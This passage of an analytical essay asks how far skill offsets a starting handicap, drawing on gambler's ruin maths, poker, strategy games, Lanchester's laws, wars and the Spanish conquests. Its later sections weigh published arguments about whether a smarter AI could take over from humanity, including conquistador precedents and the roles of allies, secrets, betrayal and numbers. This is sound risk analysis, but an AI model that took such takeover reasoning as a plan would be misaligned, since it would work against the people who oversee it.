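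It is less clear how much a longer backgammon match helps the better player. The usual rating formula multiplies the rating difference by the square root of the match length, so it predicts that a player rated 500 points higher will win 64% of one-point matches, 82% of seven-point matches and 95% of 25-point matches. However, Chow (2023) describes a study of about 19,000 matches to between 5 and 17 points, in which length made no difference to the stronger player's win rate. That rate was about 50.32% plus 2.23 percentage points for each point of difference in error rate. Chow thinks the data may be inadequate, but also finds it plausible that mistakes have little effect on the result until near the end of a match.

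For a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap between a world-class player and an intermediate one, this formula gives 72.6%. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, based on 3.3 million matches, gives 59.7% for short matches and 73.4% for long ones at the same difference. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit of a longer match comes from the first few points.

The Ultimate Backgammon Championship partly corrects for the luck of the dice by awarding one point for winning each seven-point match and another for making smaller errors (Backgammon Galaxy, *UBC2026 Final*, 2026). Even with this scoring, a player can play better than the eventual champion and still lose the title.

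### Starting with a tenth of the chips

Luck is more dangerous for a player who can run out of chips. Suppose two players have N = 100 chips between them and bet one chip at a time until one of them has them all. The better player wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, but starts with only i chips.

Let P(i) be the better player's chance of winning everything from i chips. After one bet the player has either i + 1 or i − 1 chips, so

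P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra chip adds q/p times as much to the player's chances as the one before:

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × [P(i) − P(i − 1)]

A player with no chips has lost and a player with all N has won, so P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps gives the gambler's ruin formula:

P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

A player who starts with 10 chips out of 100 and has a 55% chance of winning each bet wins all the chips about 87% of the time. In this case q/p, the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, is 0.818. Its tenth power is 0.134 and its hundredth power is practically zero. With a 51% chance per bet, q/p is 0.961 and the two powers are 0.670 and 0.018, so the player's chance of winning all the chips is 0.330/0.982, or about 34%.

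The formula doesn't work when p is exactly one half, because it divides zero by zero. In that case each player's chance of winning equals their share of the chips, which is 10% for the player with fewer chips in this example. *All In* (2024) notes that the same rule holds for three players in a fair game, even if bet sizes vary.

The better player therefore needs only a small stack for an even chance of winning. The 51% player needs about 17 of the 100 chips, and the 55% player is already the favorite with 4 against 96. Giving the opponent more chips makes little difference at 55%. A player who starts with 10 would still win about 87% of the time against an opponent with a million, although the game would take far longer. The main danger is losing the first 10 chips, and about two thirds of the 55% player's failures come within the first 100 bets.

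### Many small bets or a few large ones

These results depend heavily on the size of the bets. Suppose the 55% player must instead bet all their chips every time, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less. Starting from 10, the player has to win three times in a row to reach 20, 40 and then 80, which happens 16.6% of the time (0.55³). At 80, the player bets only the 20 chips needed to finish and has about an 85% chance of reaching 100, counting the chance to recover after a loss. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 14% chance of winning everything, only slightly better than the 10% chance in a fair game.

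| Chips per bet | Chance of winning everything at 55% per bet | Chance at 51% per bet | Average number of bets at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 34% | 766 |
| 2 | 63% | 21% | 267 |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 47 |
| 10 | 21% | 12% | 11 |
| As many as useful | 14% | 11% | 2 |

Skill can overcome a small stack over many small bets, but it barely helps over a few large ones. A player who bets all 10 chips at once has a 55% chance of doubling them. Betting one chip at a time until the stack doubles or runs out raises the chance to 88%, because the small advantage on each bet adds up while much of the luck cancels out.

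Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, describes similar models of poker tournaments and suggests calling them the small-pot and big-pot models. In the big-pot model, a player has a fixed chance of doubling their chips before going broke. Going from 10 chips to 100 takes about 3.3 doublings, so a 55% chance of each doubling again gives about a 14% chance of reaching 100.

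The weaker player, who has 90 chips, should want large bets. They win only 13% of the time with one-chip bets, but 86% with the largest useful bets. Choosing the bet size can therefore matter more than being the better player.

Data from online poker fit this pattern. Lambrecht found that players' ratings are closer together in faster tournaments, where the compulsory bets rise quickly and players soon have to risk much of their stack on one hand. They are also closer together at higher stakes, perhaps because fewer weak players enter.

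### When the model's assumptions fail

The gambler's ruin formula assumes that the better player's edge never changes, but in poker that edge depends on who else is at the table. Card Player's *Variance* says that a good player wins a lot with three weak opponents and a little with one, but loses money to the site's commission with none. If the player in the example has a 55% chance of winning on half the bets and 47% on the other half, chosen at random, the average is 51% and the chance of winning everything is 34% rather than 87%.

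Commissions can also remove a small edge. In the online games that Potter van Loon and colleagues studied, the site took 5% of most pots, up to a limit. On a two-chip pot, that is a tenth of a chip, which would reduce the 55% player's average gain per bet from 0.1 chips to 0.045 and make the 51% player lose money on average.

The bets also have to be independent for splitting a large risk into smaller ones to help. If the same event decided ten one-chip bets at a time, they would amount to a single ten-chip bet, and the 55% player's overall chance of winning would fall from 87% to 21%.

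The better player's advantage also depends on the weaker player continuing to make the same mistakes. In the model, the weaker player never improves, and the game lasts more than 700 bets on average. Suppose instead that the weaker player learns enough in the first 100 bets to make the rest of the game fair. The better player gains at most 0.1 chips per bet on average, so they have at most 20 chips on average by then. From that point, their chance of winning equals their share of the chips, so their overall chance is at most 20%.

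Real opponents can also leave the game. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that people who played fewer than 100 hands in the second six months lost about 80 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 4.6 for everyone else. They explain that a run of bad luck may force players with limited money to stop early. An opponent with plenty of chips can also leave while ahead, and the better player then cannot win the rest of those chips.

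Professionals deal with this by finding new weak opponents. Duersch and colleagues found that the average rating difference between poker opponents was about five standard deviations, compared with one or two in most of the other games. A player who must beat one particular opponent can't choose a weaker one.

Finally, the model lets players bet as little as they like, whereas poker has compulsory bets. In a typical six-player game, these cost each player 1.5 big blinds every six hands. Someone with 10 big blinds who waits for good cards will therefore run out of chips after about 40 hands. An edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands adds only 2 big blinds over those 40 hands, so a player with so few chips needs luck as well as skill.

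### Short stacks in poker

In two-player poker, having fewer chips does not make a player weaker in any single hand. If one player has $10 and the other has $90, neither can win or lose more than $10 on the hand, so the other $80 has no effect on it. Extra chips mainly let a player survive more losses, whereas a missing rook limits a chess player's options throughout the game. It is therefore more reasonable to assume a constant edge in poker than in chess.

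A small stack can even be an advantage when there are more than two players. Once a player has bet everything, nobody can make them fold, and they stay in the hand without betting more while the others can keep betting against each other. Suppose three players each put $10 into the pot, each is equally likely to have the best hand, and one has no chips left. That player has a one-in-three chance of winning $30. If one of the others then folds, the short-stacked player has only one hand left to beat, and their chance rises toward one half.

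Tournaments add another benefit because they usually pay prizes to several players. Gilbert proves, for a common model of tournament prizes, that when two players make a fair bet, everyone else's expected prize money goes up. Suppose three players have 45, 45 and 10 chips, and the prizes are $70 for first place and $30 for second. The player with 10 chips can expect about $12. If the other two bet all their chips against each other, one of them goes out, and the player with 10 chips can now expect $34. But that player's chance of finishing first is still 10%, so the benefit doesn't help someone who needs to finish first.

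The available results don't show small stacks winning more often than their share of the chips would predict. Gilbert cites a test on final tables from the World Poker Tour, a series of major tournaments, in which players with small stacks won slightly less often than predicted and players with large stacks slightly more. The model behind the prediction may be flawed, or the players with more chips may have won them by being better players.

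## Outnumbered sides in strategy games and in war

A chess player who starts without a rook usually has to play the whole game without it. In strategy games such as Civilization and StarCraft, players spend resources on new cities, workers and soldiers, so a player who starts behind can catch up by growing faster. Countries can also catch up this way, although they may lose a war before they have time to grow.

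### Computer opponents that get bonuses

In Civilization, each player starts with a settler or two and builds an empire over several hundred turns. A player can win by conquest or in other ways, such as completing a space program. Higher difficulty levels give the computer opponents bonuses but don't make them any smarter, according to PCGamesN's *The Civilization series has a difficulty problem* and, for the newest game, Civilization VII, the guide site Game8. A person who plays at the hardest level, Deity, is therefore giving odds to a poor player.

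Fans have worked out the computer's bonuses in Civilization VI from the game's files. According to the forum thread *Which file governs AI difficulty bonuses*, the computer gets no bonus at Prince difficulty, and each level above that adds the same amount. The source for the extra starting warriors is an unsigned guide, *what does changing the difficulty do in civilization 6*.

| Level | Science, culture and faith | Production and gold | Combat strength | Warriors at the start |
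|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince | – | – | – | 1 |
| King | +8% | +20% | +1 | 2 |
| Emperor | +16% | +40% | +2 | 3 |
| Immortal | +24% | +60% | +3 | 4 |
| Deity | +32% | +80% | +4 | 5 |

The guide lists higher bonuses for Deity, 40% and 100%. These would be correct if the first step already applied at Prince. A basic warrior has a combat strength of 20, so four extra points matter. According to file entries in the thread *What exactly are the advantages of each difficulty?*, the computer also gets at least one extra settler from Emperor upward, so it can found a second city immediately.

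People beat these opponents anyway, but nobody seems to have measured how often. *Fewer than 40% of players have won the game* (Loderingo, 2024) reports Steam achievement figures. By November 2024, 37.5% of players had won at least one game at some level and 6.6% had won at Deity, so about 18% of those winners had won at the hardest level. These figures count players rather than games, so they don't give a win rate, and they include many people who bought the game and hardly played it. A poster in *[GS] Under 40% of players have won a game* also points out that some settings make a Deity win trivial, such as a game that ends on points after one turn. One poster in *What levels are beatable 80% of the games?* says that some players win 80% of their Deity games, though that thread seems to be about Civilization IV.

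The players' skill at planning clearly explains most of these wins, since the computer moves its units instantly and never forgets a rule. But the computer also plays the same way every time, so experienced players know what mistakes it will make.

### How a faster-growing side catches up

Suppose the better player starts with an economy 1/R the size of the opponent's. The better player's economy grows by a fraction a per turn and the opponent's by a smaller fraction b. The two are equal after t turns, when (1 + a)^t = R(1 + b)^t, so

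t = ln R / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + b)]

| Growth per turn (better player, opponent) | Turns to catch up from a third | Turns to catch up from a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, 1% | 222 | 466 |
| 2%, 1% | 112 | 234 |
| 3%, 1% | 56 | 117 |

These rates are invented but realistic. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) gave language models strategy notes that recommend two cities by turn 40 and four by turn 80, which is growth of about 1.7% per turn.

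The size of the head start enters the formula only as a logarithm, so a tenfold lead takes about twice as long to overcome as a threefold one. The difference in growth rates matters more, because doubling it from one point to two points halves the time needed.

The Deity bonus is a harder handicap than a large starting advantage alone because it also raises the opponent's growth rate. If growth is proportional to production, a human facing an 80% bonus must get more than 1.8 times as much growth from each unit of production to keep pace.

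Growth also slows when players run out of land, and the game may end before the smaller side catches up. *CivBench* warns in its notes that an empire with three cities at turn 100 will struggle to catch one with five. In the example with growth rates of 1.5% and 1%, a player who starts with a tenth of the opponent's economy would need 466 turns to catch up, but *CivBench* games end by about turn 330.

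### Attacking before growth matters

The larger side can avoid all this by attacking early. A player who starts at a third of the opponent's size and grows 2% a turn, against the opponent's 1%, is still outproduced 1.8 to 1 after 50 turns. A strong opponent would win the game in that time. The Deity computer starts with five times as many warriors but often fails to do so.

An early attack can also help a player with no head start. Suppose two StarCraft players have each collected 1,000 minerals. One spends everything on soldiers and the other spends half on workers. The first has twice as many soldiers until the new workers have collected the 500 minerals spent on them, and can win by attacking before then. Players call this a rush. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), programs that could build only two basic kinds of soldier learned to rush because it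 won reliably.

A rush shortens the game, which leaves less time for better planning to help. It resembles the large bets that favor the weaker player in a game of chance.

### StarCraft and the speed of the player

In StarCraft II, players mine minerals and gas, build an army and try to destroy every enemy building, in real time and with most of the map hidden. The three hardest of its ten computer opponents cheat. According to the StarCraft Wiki, all three can see the enemy's units, and the hardest, Cheater: Insane, also brings back two extra minerals and two extra units of gas per trip. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) puts the mineral bonus at 40%.

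The bonus helps a player this weak surprisingly little. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) gives rough human equivalents for the ten levels. It places Elite, the best opponent that doesn't cheat, at the bottom of the Gold league, and Cheater: Insane at the bottom of Platinum, the next league up. The extra vision and income together are therefore worth about one league out of seven.

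Google DeepMind's AlphaStar was the first program to reach the top league in StarCraft II. It never started a game at a disadvantage, but the debate about it is relevant here because it concerns what counts as skill. In its first matches, made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–1. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* notes that the one loss came when AlphaStar could no longer zoom out to see more of the map than its opponent. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals. But Mein-MMO's *Google’s AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated* cites an analysis that found bursts of up to 1,500 per minute during important fights, which gave it small leads that then grew. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* concludes that superhuman speed and accuracy probably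 explain most of the result, though comparing a program's actions with a person's is difficult.

DeepMind then tightened the limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a later 2019 version that could take at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. It saw the map through a movable camera, took about 110 milliseconds to respond, and waited another 370 milliseconds on average between observations. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server.

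An earlier version, trained only to imitate human games, had a rating of 3,699. The final version averaged about 6,050 over the game's three races. If both played under the same limits, faster actions can't explain that gain. In a separate test, the program got worse under tighter action limits and slightly worse under looser ones. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that with more actions available, the program used its training to perfect small fights and learned fewer strategies.

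### Language models as strategists

Language models from early 2026 played Civilization VI poorly when they had to make every move themselves. In *CivBench*, they won three of 19 games at Prince difficulty, where no player gets a bonus, and none of four at King difficulty, on a map where conquest was the only way to win. Each game has several rivals, so an average player would also lose most of the time. But Andrews and colleagues found that in eight of the 20 defeats, the models didn't check once in the last 20 turns whether a rival was close to winning, even though they had instructions to check every 20 turns.

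In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) let two open models choose strategy, research and policies in a modified Civilization V, while the game's own program moved the units. Over 2,327 games, the models won about as often as the game's built-in player.

Newer models do far better when they write a program that plays for them. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game, a way to play practice games and an empty file for the program. The finished programs played on maps and starting positions that the agents had not seen. Against Cheater: Insane, none of the programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won a game, while three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. Hand-written and specially trained programs had already beaten all ten levels by 2018, but those took researchers much longer to build.

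The same study reports a problem much like Stockfish's trouble with chess odds. GPT-6 Astra's programs for beating Elite won 44 of 48 games at that level but at most one in six against Cheater: Insane, so practicing on equal terms did not prepare them for a disadvantage. Practicing from a disadvantage produced a program that could also win without one. Astra's best program for beating Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels.

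GPT-6 Astra's programs also won all 48 of their test games in Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization, against a single opponent at normal difficulty. Under seven other sets of conditions, they won 74% of the games that reached a result. Huang and Xiao found that adding a second opponent caused most of the difficulty.

A different system had GPT-6 make plans during the game while a faster program carried them out. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports that the system beat Elite twice, then lost to the next level up, which can see its opponent's units. Five minutes into that game, the system's army was worth 900 resources and the computer's 1,525. Three games are too few to show how much the extra vision helped the computer.

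### Lanchester's square law

An army that is 1.7 times as large has more than 1.7 times the advantage in a fight, because it does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this into equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Let A and B be the number of soldiers on each side, and let a and b be the number of enemies each soldier can disable per minute. Then

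dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes the right-hand sides equal. The difference aA² − bB² therefore stays constant during the battle, and side A wins a fight to the finish if

aA² > bB²

A side's fighting strength is thus the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number. A side outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality to match its opponent. The table shows what happens when 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000.

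| Quality of the 1,000, relative to the 3,000 | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | The larger side wins with 2,828 left |
| 4 times | The larger side wins with 2,236 left |
| 9 times | Both sides lose everyone |
| 16 times | The smaller side wins with 661 left |

If soldiers on both sides are of equal quality, the larger side destroys a force of 1,000 while losing only 172 of its own. A ninefold advantage in quality is less extreme than it sounds, because soldiers who hit three times as often and are three times as hard to hit already have it. In the *JEV-Star* defeat, if we use army value in place of numbers, GPT-6 needed about 2.9 times its opponent's quality.

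An outnumbered side that outgrows its opponent before fighting quickly reduces the quality advantage it needs. In the earlier example, where the smaller side grows 2% per turn and the larger side 1%, a side outnumbered three to one needs nine times its opponent's quality if it fights at the start, 3.4 times after 50 turns, and no advantage after 112.

Good planning can also change the numbers in each fight. If the 1,000 can attack the 3,000 in three separate groups of 1,000, one after another, they need three times the quality instead of nine. Lanchester applied this to Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a single line, the British would have been weaker, with a squared strength of 1,600 against 2,116. Nelson planned to attack half the enemy fleet with 32 ships while eight delayed the other half. The sums of squares are then 32² + 8² =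 1,088 for the British and 23² + 23² = 1,058 for their enemies.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every soldier can shoot at any enemy. His linear law fits better when soldiers fight hand to hand in a narrow pass or shell an area without seeing their targets. Under the linear law, strength is quality times numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality to match its enemy.

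Real battles follow neither law closely. J. H. Engel (1954) used the square law to reproduce daily American troop strength on Iwo Jima, but estimated the two rates from the same battle and had no comparable daily record for the Japanese. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) had daily figures for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, but found that no version of the equations with constant rates fitted them well. Soldiers take cover, reinforcements arrive, and most armies retreat or surrender long before they lose everyone.

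### What numbers have predicted in modern wars

If the square law described wars as a whole, the larger side would nearly always win. Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), tested this on wars between states since 1900, using the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list of wars and national resources. He found that having the larger population, army, economy or military budget predicted the winner little better than a coin toss.

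Biddle's explanation is what he calls the modern system, methods that armies developed during the First World War to survive heavy firepower. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to stop the enemy from shooting back. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. In March 1918 a German army with little overall advantage in numbers used these attacking methods to break through British lines. In July 1944 a much larger British force, with hundreds of tanks and heavy bombers, failed to break through a deep German defense near Caen.

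Biddle had earlier examined the 1991 Gulf War, in which American tank units destroyed Iraqi ones with almost no losses. In computer simulations of one of these battles, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts. The American technology was decisive largely because the Iraqis made mistakes, much as a chess engine that starts with less material needs its human opponent to blunder.

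Numbers can matter even though they correlate only weakly with victory. States that expect to lose usually give in without fighting, so the outnumbered states that do fight tend to have some other advantage. National totals also include troops who never reach the war. The quality of an army's methods is much harder to measure than its size, which makes it easy to credit good methods after a victory.

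Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked at much more unequal wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), those in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, judged by population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30% of about 200 such wars between 1800 and 1998. Its share of wins rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to just over half after 1950.

He attributes this to whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, targets the enemy's will to continue. The stronger side won about three quarters of the time when both used the same kind, but the weaker side won nearly two thirds of the time when they used different kinds. A guerrilla force avoids the large battles in which numbers matter most, just as a chess player who is a piece down avoids trades.

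Only a small minority of the wars fell into the second group, and coding a whole war as one strategy on each side takes a lot of judgment. Many weak sides also had powerful backers. North Vietnam, for example, got weapons from the Soviet Union and China, so its own population and army understate its strength. Above all, "winning" usually meant that the stronger side withdrew. North Vietnam beat the United States in this sense but could never have occupied it. A weak side has a much harder task if it needs to conquer the strong one rather than outlast it.

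### The Spanish conquests

Small groups have sometimes conquered much larger societies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues from three early sixteenth-century cases that someone could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire after arriving with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks modest advantages in technology and strategic experience were enough for these conquests.

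The square law can't account for Pizarro's victory at Cajamarca. Estimates of the Inca army nearby run as high as 80,000, and by that law his men would have needed to be more than 200,000 times as effective as their opponents to win an open battle. Instead, they ambushed and captured the emperor Atahualpa, who had come to a meeting with lightly armed attendants, and then ruled through him while the main army waited for orders.

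In the case of Mexico, historians object mainly to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses Indigenous allies, epidemics and steel weapons. Kokotajlo's own figures support the point about allies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. The Spaniards were around 1% of Cortés's army, and the two armies may have been about the same size. A year earlier, with far fewer allies, the Spaniards had fled the city at night with heavy losses.

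Disease also helped the Spanish greatly. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital between the two battles and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. This is fair, but Albuquerque mostly took ports that ships with cannon could defend, rather than whole empires. Kokotajlo, who had said at first that he was no historian, later read more history and reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

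Cortés's allies are the hardest part to interpret. Recruiting them took skill, and he depended on his interpreter, Malintzin, to learn who hated the Aztecs and why. This suggests that he won them by being clever, as a Diplomacy player might. But the Tlaxcalans, his most important partners, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and had plans of their own. They could reasonably think they were using him. They misjudged what would happen afterward, when the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the region.

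The Spaniards did not need to be more intelligent than the Aztecs and Incas to conquer them, and there is no reason to think they were. They had steel, horses and ships that earlier generations had developed, and some resistance to the diseases they carried. They also had better information. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of it. Intelligence contributed to all these advantages, but mostly through the work of large populations over centuries.

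Choosing famous conquests as examples also leaves out the failed attempts. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds further examples, including the Norman conquest of England, but doesn't cover how often such attempts failed. The Norman example is also doubtful because, although England was larger than Normandy, the armies at Hastings were probably about equal in size. In 1528, for example, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, nearly twice as many as Pizarro had, with the same kinds of weapons and horses. He found no empire to capture and no lasting allies, and only four of the men survived.

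## Whether the game results say anything about AI and humanity

Writers on AI risk have used chess to argue both that humanity would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI and that it might win one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity in such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles sees no point in working out how the fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

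Yudkowsky and Soares argue much the same in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. A person would have to be as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. A player can know the rules without knowing all their consequences, so when a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker one has probably missed something.

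Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two more examples from the book. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but a person with one ticket will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can follow every molecule.

This argument is a good answer to people who won't take an AI takeover seriously until they hear exactly how it would happen, but it doesn't show who would win. The prediction about Stockfish assumes that both sides start with all their pieces. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have backed Stockfish against titotal at queen odds and been wrong in nine of the first ten games. The ice cube example also depends on quantities, since a glass of hot water can melt an ice cube but not an iceberg.

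titotal makes this point by applying Miles's reasoning to the queen-odds games. If a superior opponent always wins, Stockfish should have won them. titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence, some disadvantage is too large to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but more controllable AI might therefore defeat a smarter one. titotal also admits that the games say very little about how large that disadvantage would be. It would have to be much more than 30% more people, and secrets, new technology and betrayal would all help the smarter side.

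titotal's conclusion is true but weak. A lone king can't win at chess, so some handicap certainly defeats any player, but humanity's actual advantage could still be too small. Predicting a real conflict would require three numbers: how much smarter the AI is, how far behind it starts, and how much disadvantage a given amount of extra intelligence can offset. Ratings, pieces and match results provide rough values for all three in chess. For a conflict with an AI, nobody has even agreed on the units.

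Many of titotal's readers thought that the intelligence advantage needed to overcome a handicap in chess isn't evidence of how much is needed in the real world. Some added that the real world is a far larger game, which people play like beginners, so a small advantage might be enough. A reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests extrapolating from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go. Even a perfect player can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, but superhuman programs can give people large handicaps at chess and Go.

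But a larger game doesn't always give skill more influence. No-limit poker has far more decision points than chess has positions, yet the better player wins much less reliably because of luck. The extrapolation works only if the real world resembles Go more than poker.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of the book, also calls chess a poor model. In chess both players start with equal resources, so a small difference in intelligence can be decisive, but an AI trying to take over would start far behind governments and large companies. Odds chess removes this problem but doesn't answer the review's other objections, that chess players can see the whole board and that the rules are simple enough for engines to look many moves ahead.

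*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI might not need to look far ahead, but only to make consistently slightly better decisions than people. The essay uses the example of Dota 2, a team video game with ratings from 0 to about 14,000, and estimates that each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. A top player is eight such steps above an ordinary player rated 2,000, so the odds in the top player's favor are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1.

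However, eight steps is a huge difference. A single step gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of winning. A small advantage may also not be enough for a player who starts far behind. In the earlier gambler's ruin example, a player with 10 of the 100 chips and a 51% chance of winning each one-chip bet lost everything about two times in three.

### How far ahead anyone can plan

Other writers doubt that better planning would help an AI much, because nobody can predict the world far enough ahead. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI may become far better than people at engineering, hacking and science. They expect AI to have a much smaller advantage in setting long-term strategy for a company or country, where results depend on many people who are hard to predict.

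Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on tests for army recruits. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, but earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that quick, accurate thinking is not what limits success in leadership. But boards also choose executives for their experience and contacts, and the comparison covers only the ordinary range of human ability, so it doesn't show what a mind far outside that range could do.

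The mathematics of chaos supports their view more strongly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *You can't predict a game of pinball* estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If a player measures the position to within e, and a prediction becomes useless when the error reaches L, the player can predict

n = ln(L/e) / ln 5

bounces. Take L as 2.4 centimeters, roughly the size of a bumper. Measuring to the nearest millimeter allows a prediction of two bounces, and measuring to the width of an atom allows 12. Ten million times the precision therefore adds only ten bounces.

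This limits prediction but may not limit success. A reply to the pinball essay points out that professional players score mostly by keeping the ball in parts of the table where its path is predictable. A comment on Understanding AI adds that fast control can replace good prediction. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but simple, fast control systems contain it. An AI might likewise avoid plans that depend on long chains of events and correct its course often. However, a reactor already has powerful magnets around the gas, and an AI with few resources could correct much less.

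Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says that the room for improvement above human ability varies by task. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful person, and AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Grace expects a lot of room for improvement overall, and says competition is a special case because a slightly better lawyer will still win more cases, even though they may not produce more justice.

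Grace also doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. But Grace thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilizations probably could take over.

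In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with human-like abilities could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In that case, the AI's advantage would come partly from numbers, which odds games between one engine and one person don't test.

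Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Grace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think chess gives a misleading idea of AI's potential because machines win at it largely through speed. In many other areas, they say, the world is too random for anyone to do much better than people already do. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor says his doubts began with research on predicting civil wars. He and Narayanan found serious errors in studies that claimed great success with machine learning. Once they corrected these errors, the complex models did no better than much older statistical methods.

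*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that people often mistake a human limit for a natural one. Predictions of protein structure stayed at about 40% accuracy until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and speed was not the main obstacle. This is a good reason not to assume that people are near the limit in any particular field. But a protein doesn't change shape because somebody predicted it, whereas voters, markets and armies respond to attempts to influence them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar point about social systems.

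In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Experiments and machines take time, data may not exist, some systems are chaotic, people and legal rules get in the way, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments. He does not think the limits make AI safe, and Understanding AI quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really really badly".

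### Forecasting and persuasion

According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at forecasting or persuasion than people with AI tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that claims about people who use AI are hard to test, because those people can always copy the AI's answer. Comparing AI with the best people working without it would be a fairer test.

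Forecasting studies usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 80%, the score is 0.04 if it happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who is always 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, averages

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

or, in general, p(1 − p). This formula makes the scores easier to interpret. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about world events. The superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

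| Forecaster in 2024 | Brier score | Accuracy of a well-calibrated forecaster with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 89% |
| General public | 0.121 | 86% |
| Best language model, with the crowd's forecasts | 0.122 | 86% |
| Best language model, without them | 0.136 | 84% |

In 2024 the best models were therefore about as good as the public. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The system did worse than the market price on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the price worked better than the price alone.

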